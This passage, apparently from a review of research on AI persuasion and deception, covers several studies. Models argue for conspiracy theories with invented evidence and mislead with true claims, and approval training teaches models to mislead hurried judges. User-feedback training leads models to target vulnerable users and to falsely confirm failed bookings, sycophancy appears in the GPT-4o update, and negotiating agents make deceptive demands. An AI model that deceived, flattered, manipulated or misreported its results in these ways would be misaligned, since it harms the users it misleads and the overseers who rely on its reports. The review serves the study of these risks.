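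Claude's lead over the human persuaders was larger for dishonest advice than for honest advice. People followed Claude's honest advice 3.5 percentage points more often than a human's (95 per cent interval 0.8 to 6.1) and its dishonest advice 10.3 points more often (5.9 to 14.8). Most people followed honest advice whoever gave it, which left less room for a lead. But when Liu and colleagues dropped the 12 easiest questions, Claude's lead for honest advice shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer significant, while its lead for dishonest advice was still 9.7 points.

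Whether Claude's lies moved people further than its truths depends on the scale. About a third of the questions were forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would rise, for which Claude knew only the recent trend. Without those, honest Claude raised accuracy by about 14 points and dishonest Claude lowered it by about 19, from a starting level of roughly 80 per cent. But accuracy could rise by only about 20 points, while it could fall by 80. Honest Claude had the larger effect on the odds of a right answer, multiplying them by about four (from 80 to 94 per cent), while dishonest Claude divided them by about 2.6 (from 80 to 61 per cent).

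A second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, gave the opposite result. Liu and colleagues replaced the forecasts with questions about conspiracy theories and personal finance. People got 75.3 per cent right on their own, 83.6 per cent after honest advice from DeepSeek and 57.8 per cent after dishonest advice. Dishonest advice had the larger effect by either measure. Together, the two experiments show no consistent advantage for truth or lies, but in both, the model could mislead people who were paid for correct answers.

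Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude did well partly because it sounded certain. It used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more than the human persuaders did, and an exploratory analysis linked those words to success. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI in the contest with expert persuaders used fewer words expressing certainty than its human opponents and still won, so confident wording can't be a general explanation.

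### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

People may hold on to their views about the world more firmly than to a guess in a quiz. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their confidence again. An automated check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false.

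In the table, false claims are those that scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy, so the percentages aren't comparable with those from the British studies. Every model except the third was allowed to invent evidence.

| Model | Belief after it argued for the theory | Belief after it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
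| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it raised belief in a theory by arguing for it about as much as it lowered belief by arguing against it. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no clear difference, since the standard model argued for the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was told to.

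The experiments had no control group, so the comparison between the two directions is uncertain. If conversation alone lowered belief in these theories by two points, the first row would mean that arguing for a theory raised belief by 15.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by only 10.1. Costello and colleagues rely instead on earlier experiments in which people who chatted about something else hardly changed their beliefs. If that was also true here, the two effects were about equal on average.

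Although the averages don't show it, the case against a theory produced more large shifts in belief than the case for it. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. The case against also had more effect on what people said they would share. In the fourth experiment, participants drafted a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After the case against, the proportion who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 points. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, it rose by less than nine points, and neither rise was quite significant. The researchers measured intentions rather than actual posts because they didn't want to cause anyone to publish a conspiracy theory.

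Gemini's claims were false twice as often as Claude's, yet Claude raised belief by seven points more. The models differ in many other ways, so this only suggests that making false claims more often doesn't make a model more persuasive. The count of false claims also includes statements of the theory itself, which is nearly always false, so a model that repeats its conclusion looks less accurate than one that mostly presents evidence.

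### Forbidding false claims

The comparison between the second and third rows of the table is better evidence, because both rows use the same model. Costello and colleagues stopped allowing GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful claims. With this change, the model lowered belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as before, but it raised belief by only 4.6 points instead of 11.9, a drop of about 60 per cent.

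Some of that drop came from the model changing sides. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations, GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory as instructed, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, it must have risen by about 7.8 points, since

0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

The fall from 11.9 to 7.8 is a little more than half of the total drop, so weaker arguments mattered at least as much as changing sides, although Costello and colleagues emphasize changing sides more. This split is approximate, because the model probably changed sides on the theories with the least true evidence behind them.

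False claims made GPT-4o more persuasive when it had to argue for something false. It gained about eight points with mostly true claims, and false claims added roughly four more. When it argued for something true, false claims added nothing measurable. The number of checkable claims per conversation was almost the same in the two experiments (12.6 and 12.0, averaged over both directions), so the smaller gain with mostly true claims seems to come from which claims the model could use, not how many. This fits the British results, in which models could usually find true claims for either side of a policy.

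The comparison between the two experiments is limited because the researchers recruited participants for each separately, and those in the truth-only experiment were about eleven years younger on average. The researchers also didn't register the truth-only experiment separately in advance. The effect of arguing against the theories stayed stable, which makes it less likely that the difference in participants explains the drop.

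The fourth experiment also included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which behaved much like this without being told to. When asked to argue for a conspiracy theory and allowed to invent evidence, it complied in only 21 per cent of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others. Only 3.6 per cent of its claims were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. Developers can therefore build a capable model that mostly refuses to mislead people in this way, though the models from the other three developers didn't refuse.

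### What listeners notice

Listeners in the contest with expert persuaders seem to have barely been able to tell when they were hearing falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners' ratings afterwards of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Errors in the automated fact-checking and short conversations with only two or three claims to check would weaken the correlation, but even if they had halved it, the true figure would be only 0.1. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot.

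In Costello and colleagues' first conspiracy experiment, people seemed to prefer the model that misled them. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the model arguing against the theory, and found it more informative and less adversarial. Their trust in AI also rose more. They had chosen theories they half believed, so a model that agreed with them may have been more pleasant to talk to. But in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, people gave better ratings to the model that argued against the theory.

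The quiz takers did become warier. Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success with right answers showed no clear decline. Liu and colleagues found that after quiz takers had stayed at least 80 per cent confident in a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. There was no such drop with human persuaders. People who already know an answer can catch a lie and then discount what the speaker tells them next. But few people can check a statistic about pension reform from memory, and listeners who don't notice an error have no reason to become suspicious.

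Telling people about the falsehoods worked much better. After the first conspiracy experiment, participants who had heard the case for their theory read that the AI might have used false information, and then a second model rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. One participant in the second experiment went from 49 to 99 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, then dropped to 10 per cent after the correction. Corrections are rarely made under such good conditions. These came within minutes, and the correcting model had access to the whole conversation and the first model's instructions.

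### Misleading with true claims

Most of what GPT-4o told people in support of conspiracy theories was true, even when it had permission to lie. In the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, nearly as much as in the conversations overall. In the truth-only experiment, it rose by 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues describe the model's use of true statements to create a false impression as paltering.

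Two items from the DeepSeek quiz show how an agent could mislead someone with true claims. One correctly states that the US Public Health Service lied to black men about treating their syphilis for more than 40 years, and the other falsely states that American agencies created AIDS and gave it to black and gay men. An agent arguing for the false item could describe the syphilis study accurately and ask what else the government might have hidden. A fact-checker would rate every claim true. The listener might still conclude that the AIDS story is probably true, although the syphilis study is no evidence about where the virus came from.

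Checking claims one by one misses deception that lies in how an agent selects, orders or emphasizes its claims. It can't detect facts the agent left out. It also counts a wrong date in an otherwise sound argument the same as an invented study on which the whole case depends. An agent could therefore improve its accuracy score while misleading people just as much.

Measuring what listeners believe afterwards avoids the problem. In the quiz, a wrong answer counted against the persuader whether a lie or a misleading truth had caused it, and the conspiracy experiments measured belief in the theory as a whole. Researchers can't score political opinions as correct or incorrect, but they could test the factual beliefs those opinions often rest on. For example, they could ask listeners how much car traffic changed in a city that made its buses free, and see whether the conversation moved their answers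 towards the true figure or away from it.

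## Training on approval and the deception it can produce

In the quiz and conspiracy experiments, researchers told or allowed the models to mislead people, but training can produce deception without any such instruction or permission. Developers often train models on approval, which means that people mark the answers they like and training makes similar answers more likely. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, training rewards those too. These developers may only want better answers, whereas the makers of the reward model in the British studies were aiming for persuasion, since it predicted changes of opinion.

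### Correctness, approval and the training score

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers want correctness, which experts with unlimited time could judge. They can realistically collect only approval from people who spend a few minutes on each answer. The model learns from a training score, usually produced by a reward model that stands in for these people.

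Suppose the agent from the bus example answers residents' yes-or-no questions about a long council report, and a hurried reader approves or rejects each answer. The approval rates in this table are invented.

| Answer | Reward for correctness | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Right, skilfully argued | 1 | 85% |
| Wrong, skilfully argued | 0 | 70% |
| Right, plainly argued | 1 | 60% |
| Wrong, plainly argued | 0 | 20% |

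Under a reward for approval, a skilfully argued wrong answer beats a plainly argued right one. A right answer with a skilful argument does better still, so approval training favours misleading answers mainly when right ones are hard to find. If the agent is right in a share p of cases, and readers approve a share a of its right answers and b of its wrong ones, its total approval is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

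When the arguments are plain and half the answers are right, approval is 40 per cent. Raising accuracy to 70 per cent would raise approval to 48 per cent, while improving the arguments without improving accuracy would raise it to 77.5 per cent. Training on approval would therefore mostly improve the arguments.

Better arguments also weaken the reward for accuracy. Correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval by a − b, which is 40 percentage points when the arguments are plain but only 15 when they are skilful. If wrong answers are approved more often than right ones (b > a), training favours wrong answers.

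Another problem is that the reward model that scores answers in training may have less information than a human reader. If it can't see the council report, it can score an answer only on its argument. It will then give right and wrong answers about the same score when they are equally well argued, so it hardly rewards accuracy.

### A test with human judges

Wen and colleagues tested the argument on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers started from small open models, Llama 2 and Deepseek-Coder, each with 7 billion weights. They first trained the models to imitate good examples, then applied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

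They trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies and pick the better one. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This imitated the judges, who had checked each program with two or three simple tests in a pilot study.

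Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, a freelancing website, judged the answers to the reading task. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and earned from $1 for a confident mistake to $9 for a confident correct judgement. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

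| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more answers, although correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. False approvals rose by 24.1 points in the first reading setting and by 18.3 points for programs.

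In the first reading setting, the judges also did worse than chance. They misjudged 58.5 per cent of answers, up from 42.9 per cent before the model was trained. If about half of the model's answers were right, the error rate is ½ + ½(b − a), where a and b are the rates at which people approved right and wrong answers. By that formula, people seem to have approved wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones after training. Before training, they had approved right answers about 14 points more often.

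These figures are imprecise because Wen and colleagues compared false approvals only on questions that both versions of a model got wrong, about 100 per setting. If each answer received one judgement, the margin of error on each increase would be about 13 points. It is more certain that false approvals rose, because they did so in all three settings and between 71 and 90 per cent of the judges made more mistakes after the model was trained.

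The judges' explanations suggest that before training, the reading model often argued for both answers at once or cited irrelevant evidence, and that afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its fabrications more convincing. In one case it invented a quotation about the benefits of free access to research, and a judge gave the economic statistics in it as the reason for agreeing. Programs written after training were harder to read, with fewer separate functions, and often passed every test a judge wrote. One such program passed only 27 per cent of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program passed 58 per cent, but the judge easily found its error.

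Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself. Accuracy improved, and false approvals rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect training score, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the reading experiment while rerunning its code for a planned extension of the work. They reported them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference. The code cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the model. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from the shortened ones.

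A model that answered all the remaining questions correctly and guessed the rest would be right about 57 per cent of the time, so training could improve accuracy only slightly. The reward model was not given the story, so it could score an argument only by how it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98 per cent of its answers, whatever the question.

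They then fixed these problems for the Chatbot Arena setting. They gave the model and the reward model the full text of the story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed close to 50 per cent.

The improvement came partly from the stories and partly from the other changes. When Chandna and colleagues removed the stories again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the training score rose. They use such a fall as their test for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the reward). This run contradicts their conclusion that the missing information was entirely responsible for the original reward hacking, because the information was missing here too and reward hacking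 didn't appear. Their test would also miss a model that learned to argue more and more convincingly for its guesses without becoming less accurate, which is the behaviour Wen and colleagues were worried about.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges, so they can't say whether people would still approve more wrong answers after the fixes. They also did not retrain the model in the other reading setting, which produced the 24.1-point increase, though its reward model lacked the stories too. For the programming task, they only inspected the code and data. About a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs.

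Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose. They argue that people with little time can't check a long article either, and that training software often shortens texts. They had disclosed part of this design, since an appendix to their paper lists what the reward model received and the passage isn't on the list. But their human judges had the passage and three minutes to search it, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. The defence is even weaker for the shortened stories, because a developer who wants correct answers would normally give the model the text it is being asked about.

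The reading experiment is therefore good evidence about the special case where neither the model nor the reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones. In that case, approval training can still make the answers more convincing, and people will accept more of the wrong ones. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens when both have the information they need. The criticism applies less to the programming result, because most of the descriptions were complete and the reward depended on running the program. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that these experiments show how much misleading behaviour ordinary training produces.

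A model in this position may have had no true answer to conceal. That could explain why Wen and colleagues did little better than chance when they tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The same method had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage programs.

### Simulated users and a vulnerable minority

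Companies can also train on feedback from their own users, which is free to collect. Paid judges usually score answers to other people's questions, but users write the messages being answered, and those messages may reveal what they want to hear. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the risk that a model learns to exploit such clues. They trained Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training, and used language models to play the users and produce their ratings.

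Their algorithm was Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). It learns from single replies marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons better than methods that need pairs of replies. In each round:

1. The model held conversations with simulated users, and the software added up the ratings in each conversation.
2. The software kept the best-rated and worst-rated sixteenths.
3. Training made the replies in the first group more probable and those in the second less probable.
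4. The updated model held the next round of conversations.

The researchers chose four situations in which they expected ratings to reward bad behaviour.

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful urge | Support for acting on it | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Apparent success | To claim that the booking had worked, or to discourage the trip |
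| A user is unsure about a risky activity | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family learned similar behaviour. The booking situation is the clearest case of deception. Users rated the false confirmation highly because they couldn't see the error message and gave their ratings before they could discover that no flight had been booked.

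Most real people with a drug problem would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first situation with only some users rewarding encouragement. Even when these were just 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage them and still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

The model could target vulnerable users because each conversation began with a profile of the user, and theirs described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Encouraging only these users earned good ratings from both groups, whereas encouraging everyone would have earned bad ratings from the other 98 per cent. The model also learned to target vulnerable users when the profiles differed in other ways, so the result didn't depend on the word "gullible". Selecting conversations by rating can also increase a small group's influence. If an algorithm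 keeps only the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, a group of 2 per cent could supply almost a third of the positive examples, provided its ratings were the highest.

Behaviour that a model directs at only some users is hard to find by testing it on average users. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The trained models often scored no worse than the original, and the model that targeted the 2 per cent scored about the same. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. An operator who relied on those tests could wrongly conclude that the problem had been fixed.

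Using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but in the booking situation the model switched to another form of deception. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. The filter detected false confirmations more easily than self-serving suggestions.

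Williams and colleagues designed the ratings themselves, so their experiments can't show how common such ratings are among real people. They also describe their version of the risky-activity situation as unrealistic. The experiments do show that an ordinary algorithm can find and exploit a small group of vulnerable users without anyone telling it to look for them. A company would therefore need to know how its most vulnerable users rate replies, as well as the average rating.

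### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

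OpenAI's checks before the release had much the same weakness as the reward. Its automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small group of users, people seemed to like the new version, but users' approval is unlikely to reveal whether a model has learned to please them. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

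By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. The next day it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of such behaviour may have affected many conversations.

The case shows that real users' ratings can favour behaviour that the developer considers harmful. It is weaker evidence about deception, because OpenAI didn't report how many false statements the updated model made or how many people believed them, and flattery can be insincere without being false. The company also changed several things at once, including how the model used new data and its memory of earlier conversations. It called its explanation an early assessment, and nobody outside the company can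 check it by retraining the model without the ratings.

### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

A seller or a campaign might train a model on an audience's choices instead of its ratings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this for product pitches, election statements and social media posts. A model wrote two messages from the same source, such as an Amazon product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, then chose between the messages. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's open model Qwen3 8B to imitate the message the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

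They then tested the trained models against the originals on 1,024 new sources for each task and had GPT-4o check the messages for claims that the source didn't support. The table gives the results for the second version of the training. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
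|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehood rose in five of the six rows, although the models were instructed to be truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was silicone when the source didn't mention the material. A post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. But most of the increases are small. Qwen's misleading sales pitches went from about 9 in 1,024 to 13, which El and Zou report as a 39.6 per cent increase. Only Qwen's rise on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is clearly too large to be chance. The standard deviations that El and Zou give can't show whether the other increases are chance, because they come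 from checking the same messages three times.

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The "increase in sales" is a win rate of 56.3 per cent in a choice between two pitches, which is weak evidence of how many more people would buy the product.

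El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. The trained models won by similar or larger margins. On average, misleading sales pitches again became more common, but disinformation in election statements did not increase. Competition for an audience can make a model more persuasive without making it less truthful, and the result seems to depend on the audience, the task and the model.

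The researchers also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. In 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent), people thought the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy. The gain from training against simulated buyers therefore carried over to real people. The additional false claims can't explain this gain, because the share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 percentage points after training. Even if each additional misleading pitch had turned an even contest into a certain win, together they would have added less than 0.2 points to a result about 6 points above an even split. Here too, most of the falsehood looks like a by-product of learning to write more appealing messages.

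El and Zou also tried to train a commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which rejected the election data. They report no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

### Rewarding truthful conversations

Developers can also use the training score to reduce deception, if they can measure it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, did this with a measure of the listener's beliefs. They had one model play a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house, and another play the buyer. The house has five features, and after each reply by the seller a model estimates what the buyer believes about them. The measure, called belief misalignment, is

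(distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) / number of the seller's replies

If the house has no garage and the buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 that it has one, the distance for that feature is 0.5. A seller who hints at a garage and raises the belief to 0.9 increases the distance by 0.4, whether or not the hint was literally false. But silence about a drawback doesn't increase the distance if the buyer's belief stays the same.

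Twenty people rated how deceptive the agents were in 60 conversations from this situation and three others. Their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.79) than with the share of false statements (0.61).

Abdulhai and colleagues first measured models that had not been told to deceive. In the house situation, Meta's conversation-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B misled the buyer much more than the version without that training (0.67 compared with 0.20, rescaled to a range of 0 to 1). When the models gave nutrition advice, the same training reduced the score from 0.52 to 0.33. The researchers suggest that conversation training discourages misinformation when accuracy helps with the task, but makes a model better at deception when deception helps. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of approval training from that of Meta's other training stages, and the model without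 conversation training may have misled the buyer less because it was worse at selling.

The smaller Llama 3.1 8B was then trained on the house situation with several methods and rewards. One of these rewards, task reward, measures how well the seller did.

| Version | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No training for conversation | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Meta's version for conversation | 0.53 | 0.49 |
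| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarding only task success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarding success and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, rewarding low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced misalignment the most, by 77.6 per cent compared with Meta's version. Task reward fell by about a quarter, although Abdulhai and colleagues say that task performance did not suffer significantly.

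The drop in task reward may not be due to greater honesty, because KTO also reduced task reward to 0.40 when training rewarded only task success. The reinforcement learning seems to have worked badly for selling in general. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations, a much simpler method, roughly halved misalignment compared with Meta's version and left task reward almost unchanged. At least in this situation, a seller could mislead buyers far less and still do about as well.

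Telling a model to be truthful was less reliable. With such an instruction, the score of Google's Gemma 2 27B fell from 0.48 to 0.33, but Llama 70B's rose from 0.67 to 0.75.

Using models as buyers weakens this approach. Abdulhai and colleagues trained the seller to lower a model's estimate of what the buyer believed, then tested it with the same measure. Some of PPO's improvement could therefore come from fitting that model's quirks. A better test would have people talk with the trained seller and then answer questions about the house.

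## Diplomacy and negotiation with people

Training an agent against a model can teach it tricks that work only on models. Researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory had this problem in 2017 when they trained small negotiating agents against a model and then had them bargain with people. In 2022 the company, by then renamed Meta, published Cicero, an agent that plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates with the other players in English. Both projects combined training with planning, and in both the agents misled people without being instructed to.

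### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, had pairs of players negotiate in free text over how to divide five to seven objects. Each player had private values for the objects, which added up to 10 for the whole collection, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

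They first trained a neural network, far simpler than today's language models, to imitate the conversations. It compromised too readily, so they tried two ways of making it pursue its own score. One was reinforcement learning, in which the agent negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitation model. They kept the copy fixed because, when both agents learned, their messages drifted away from human language. The other was planning, which left the weights unchanged. Before each message, the agent drafted ten replies, simulated the rest of the negotiation five times for each, and sent the reply with the highest average score.

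| Agent | Score against the imitation model (no people) | Score against people | People's score | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

In experiments by Lewis and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against a model trained by imitation but lowered it by 0.4 against people. With people, it beat imitation only in the negotiations that ended in a deal (6.4 points compared with 6.2), though the researchers report the advantage without this qualification. The agents trained for score tended to repeat the same demand in new words. This worked against the model, but people often left without a deal and scored nothing. Planning alone added half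 a point against people. The agent that combined both methods outscored its human partners, but only because their score had fallen so far, and it did no better than an agent trained only by imitation.

Lewis and colleagues also report that their agents learned to deceive. In their example, the agent with both methods got points only for the two hats, worth five each. It first asked for the hats and four books that were worthless to it. When the person refused, it conceded the books, kept the hats and scored all 10 points. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and the researchers found "numerous cases" of it, but they don't say how many or whether the imitation agent also asked for worthless objects. The person in the example might have accepted the final deal at the start, since it gave them six of their ten points. The example therefore shows that the agent made a misleading demand, but it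 doesn't show that training made such demands more common or that they raised the agent's score.

Another habit, beginning a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then making a counter-offer, is easier to trace to the agent's training method. In the human conversations, those words usually came at the end, so the simulated partner seldom kept negotiating after them. Real partners kept negotiating and found the habit frustrating.

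### How Cicero chooses its moves

In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres on a map. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. A unit can rarely advance without another unit's support, so players need allies, but no agreement is binding.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published in *Science* in December 2022, built Cicero from a language model with 2.7 billion weights and a separate planning program. During a turn, the agent works as follows:

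1. An imitation model, trained on human games, reads the board and the conversations and estimates how likely each player is to make each move.
2. The planner adjusts these estimates according to how much each move would benefit the player making it.
3. The planner chooses Cicero's own move, and a move to suggest to the player it is about to write to.
4. The language model drafts messages that fit the two moves.
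5. Filters discard bad drafts, and Cicero sends one that passes.

The agent recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn it plays the latest version.

The second step uses this rule, where a is a possible move:

probability of a ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability the imitation model gives to move a, Q(a) is the move's expected value to the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose a player has two moves. People make move A 80 per cent of the time, and its value is 0. They make move B 20 per cent of the time, and its value is 1.

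| λ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.80 | 0.2 × e² = 1.48 | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.80 | 0.2 × e^0.5 = 0.33 | 71% | 29% |

The rule maximizes expected value minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from the human probabilities. The larger λ is, the more weight the planner's predictions give to usual human moves over better ones. Because the value of one player's move depends on what the others do, the planner applies the rule repeatedly, each time using the latest predictions for everyone else, and averages the results.

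This also lets Cicero cope with lies without a lie detector. If England promises to leave the Channel, the imitation model assigns that move a higher probability. But if staying would benefit England greatly, the exponential term raises the predicted probability of staying.

The values come from reinforcement learning, with copies of the agent playing each other without conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues used a version of the same rule to keep the copies close to human play. An earlier agent trained only by playing itself had done badly in games with several people because it had not learned what human allies expect. Lewis and colleagues had the same problem when their agents' language drifted from human language.

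### How Cicero writes its messages

Cicero's language model learned by imitating nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy, and was not trained to be persuasive. To connect the messages with moves, the researchers labelled each message with the orders it implied for the sender and the recipient. A message that promised support to an ally was labelled with the support order, even if the sender went on to attack. The model thus learned which messages go with which moves, and during play the planner supplied the moves Cicero intended to make.

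The model that produced the labels had to learn from players who did what they said, so that the labels would reflect what messages claimed. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), the researchers therefore estimated how likely the other side was to write something like "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn, and removed the 5 per cent of turns with the highest estimates.

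Two experts judged unfiltered messages in 126 game situations. They found 93 per cent consistent with the agent's plan when the language model was given the planned moves, and 83 per cent when it was given only the board and the conversation. Filters then removed many of the remaining errors. In tournament games, a set of 16 classifiers rejected 53 per cent of drafts as probable nonsense. In a test, another filter caught 65 per cent of drafts that contradicted the plan.

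Another filter used the planner to predict how everyone would move after reading a draft, and discarded drafts that made Cicero's intended move less valuable. This resembles best-of-k selection in the British political studies, but the score is based on predicted moves instead of predicted changes of opinion. The filter against contradicting the plan also selected for influence, since it favoured messages that strengthened the other player's belief that Cicero would make its intended move. The gain from judging drafts by strategic value seems modest, as experts preferred the accepted messages to the rejected ones 62 per cent of the time.

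### Results in an online league

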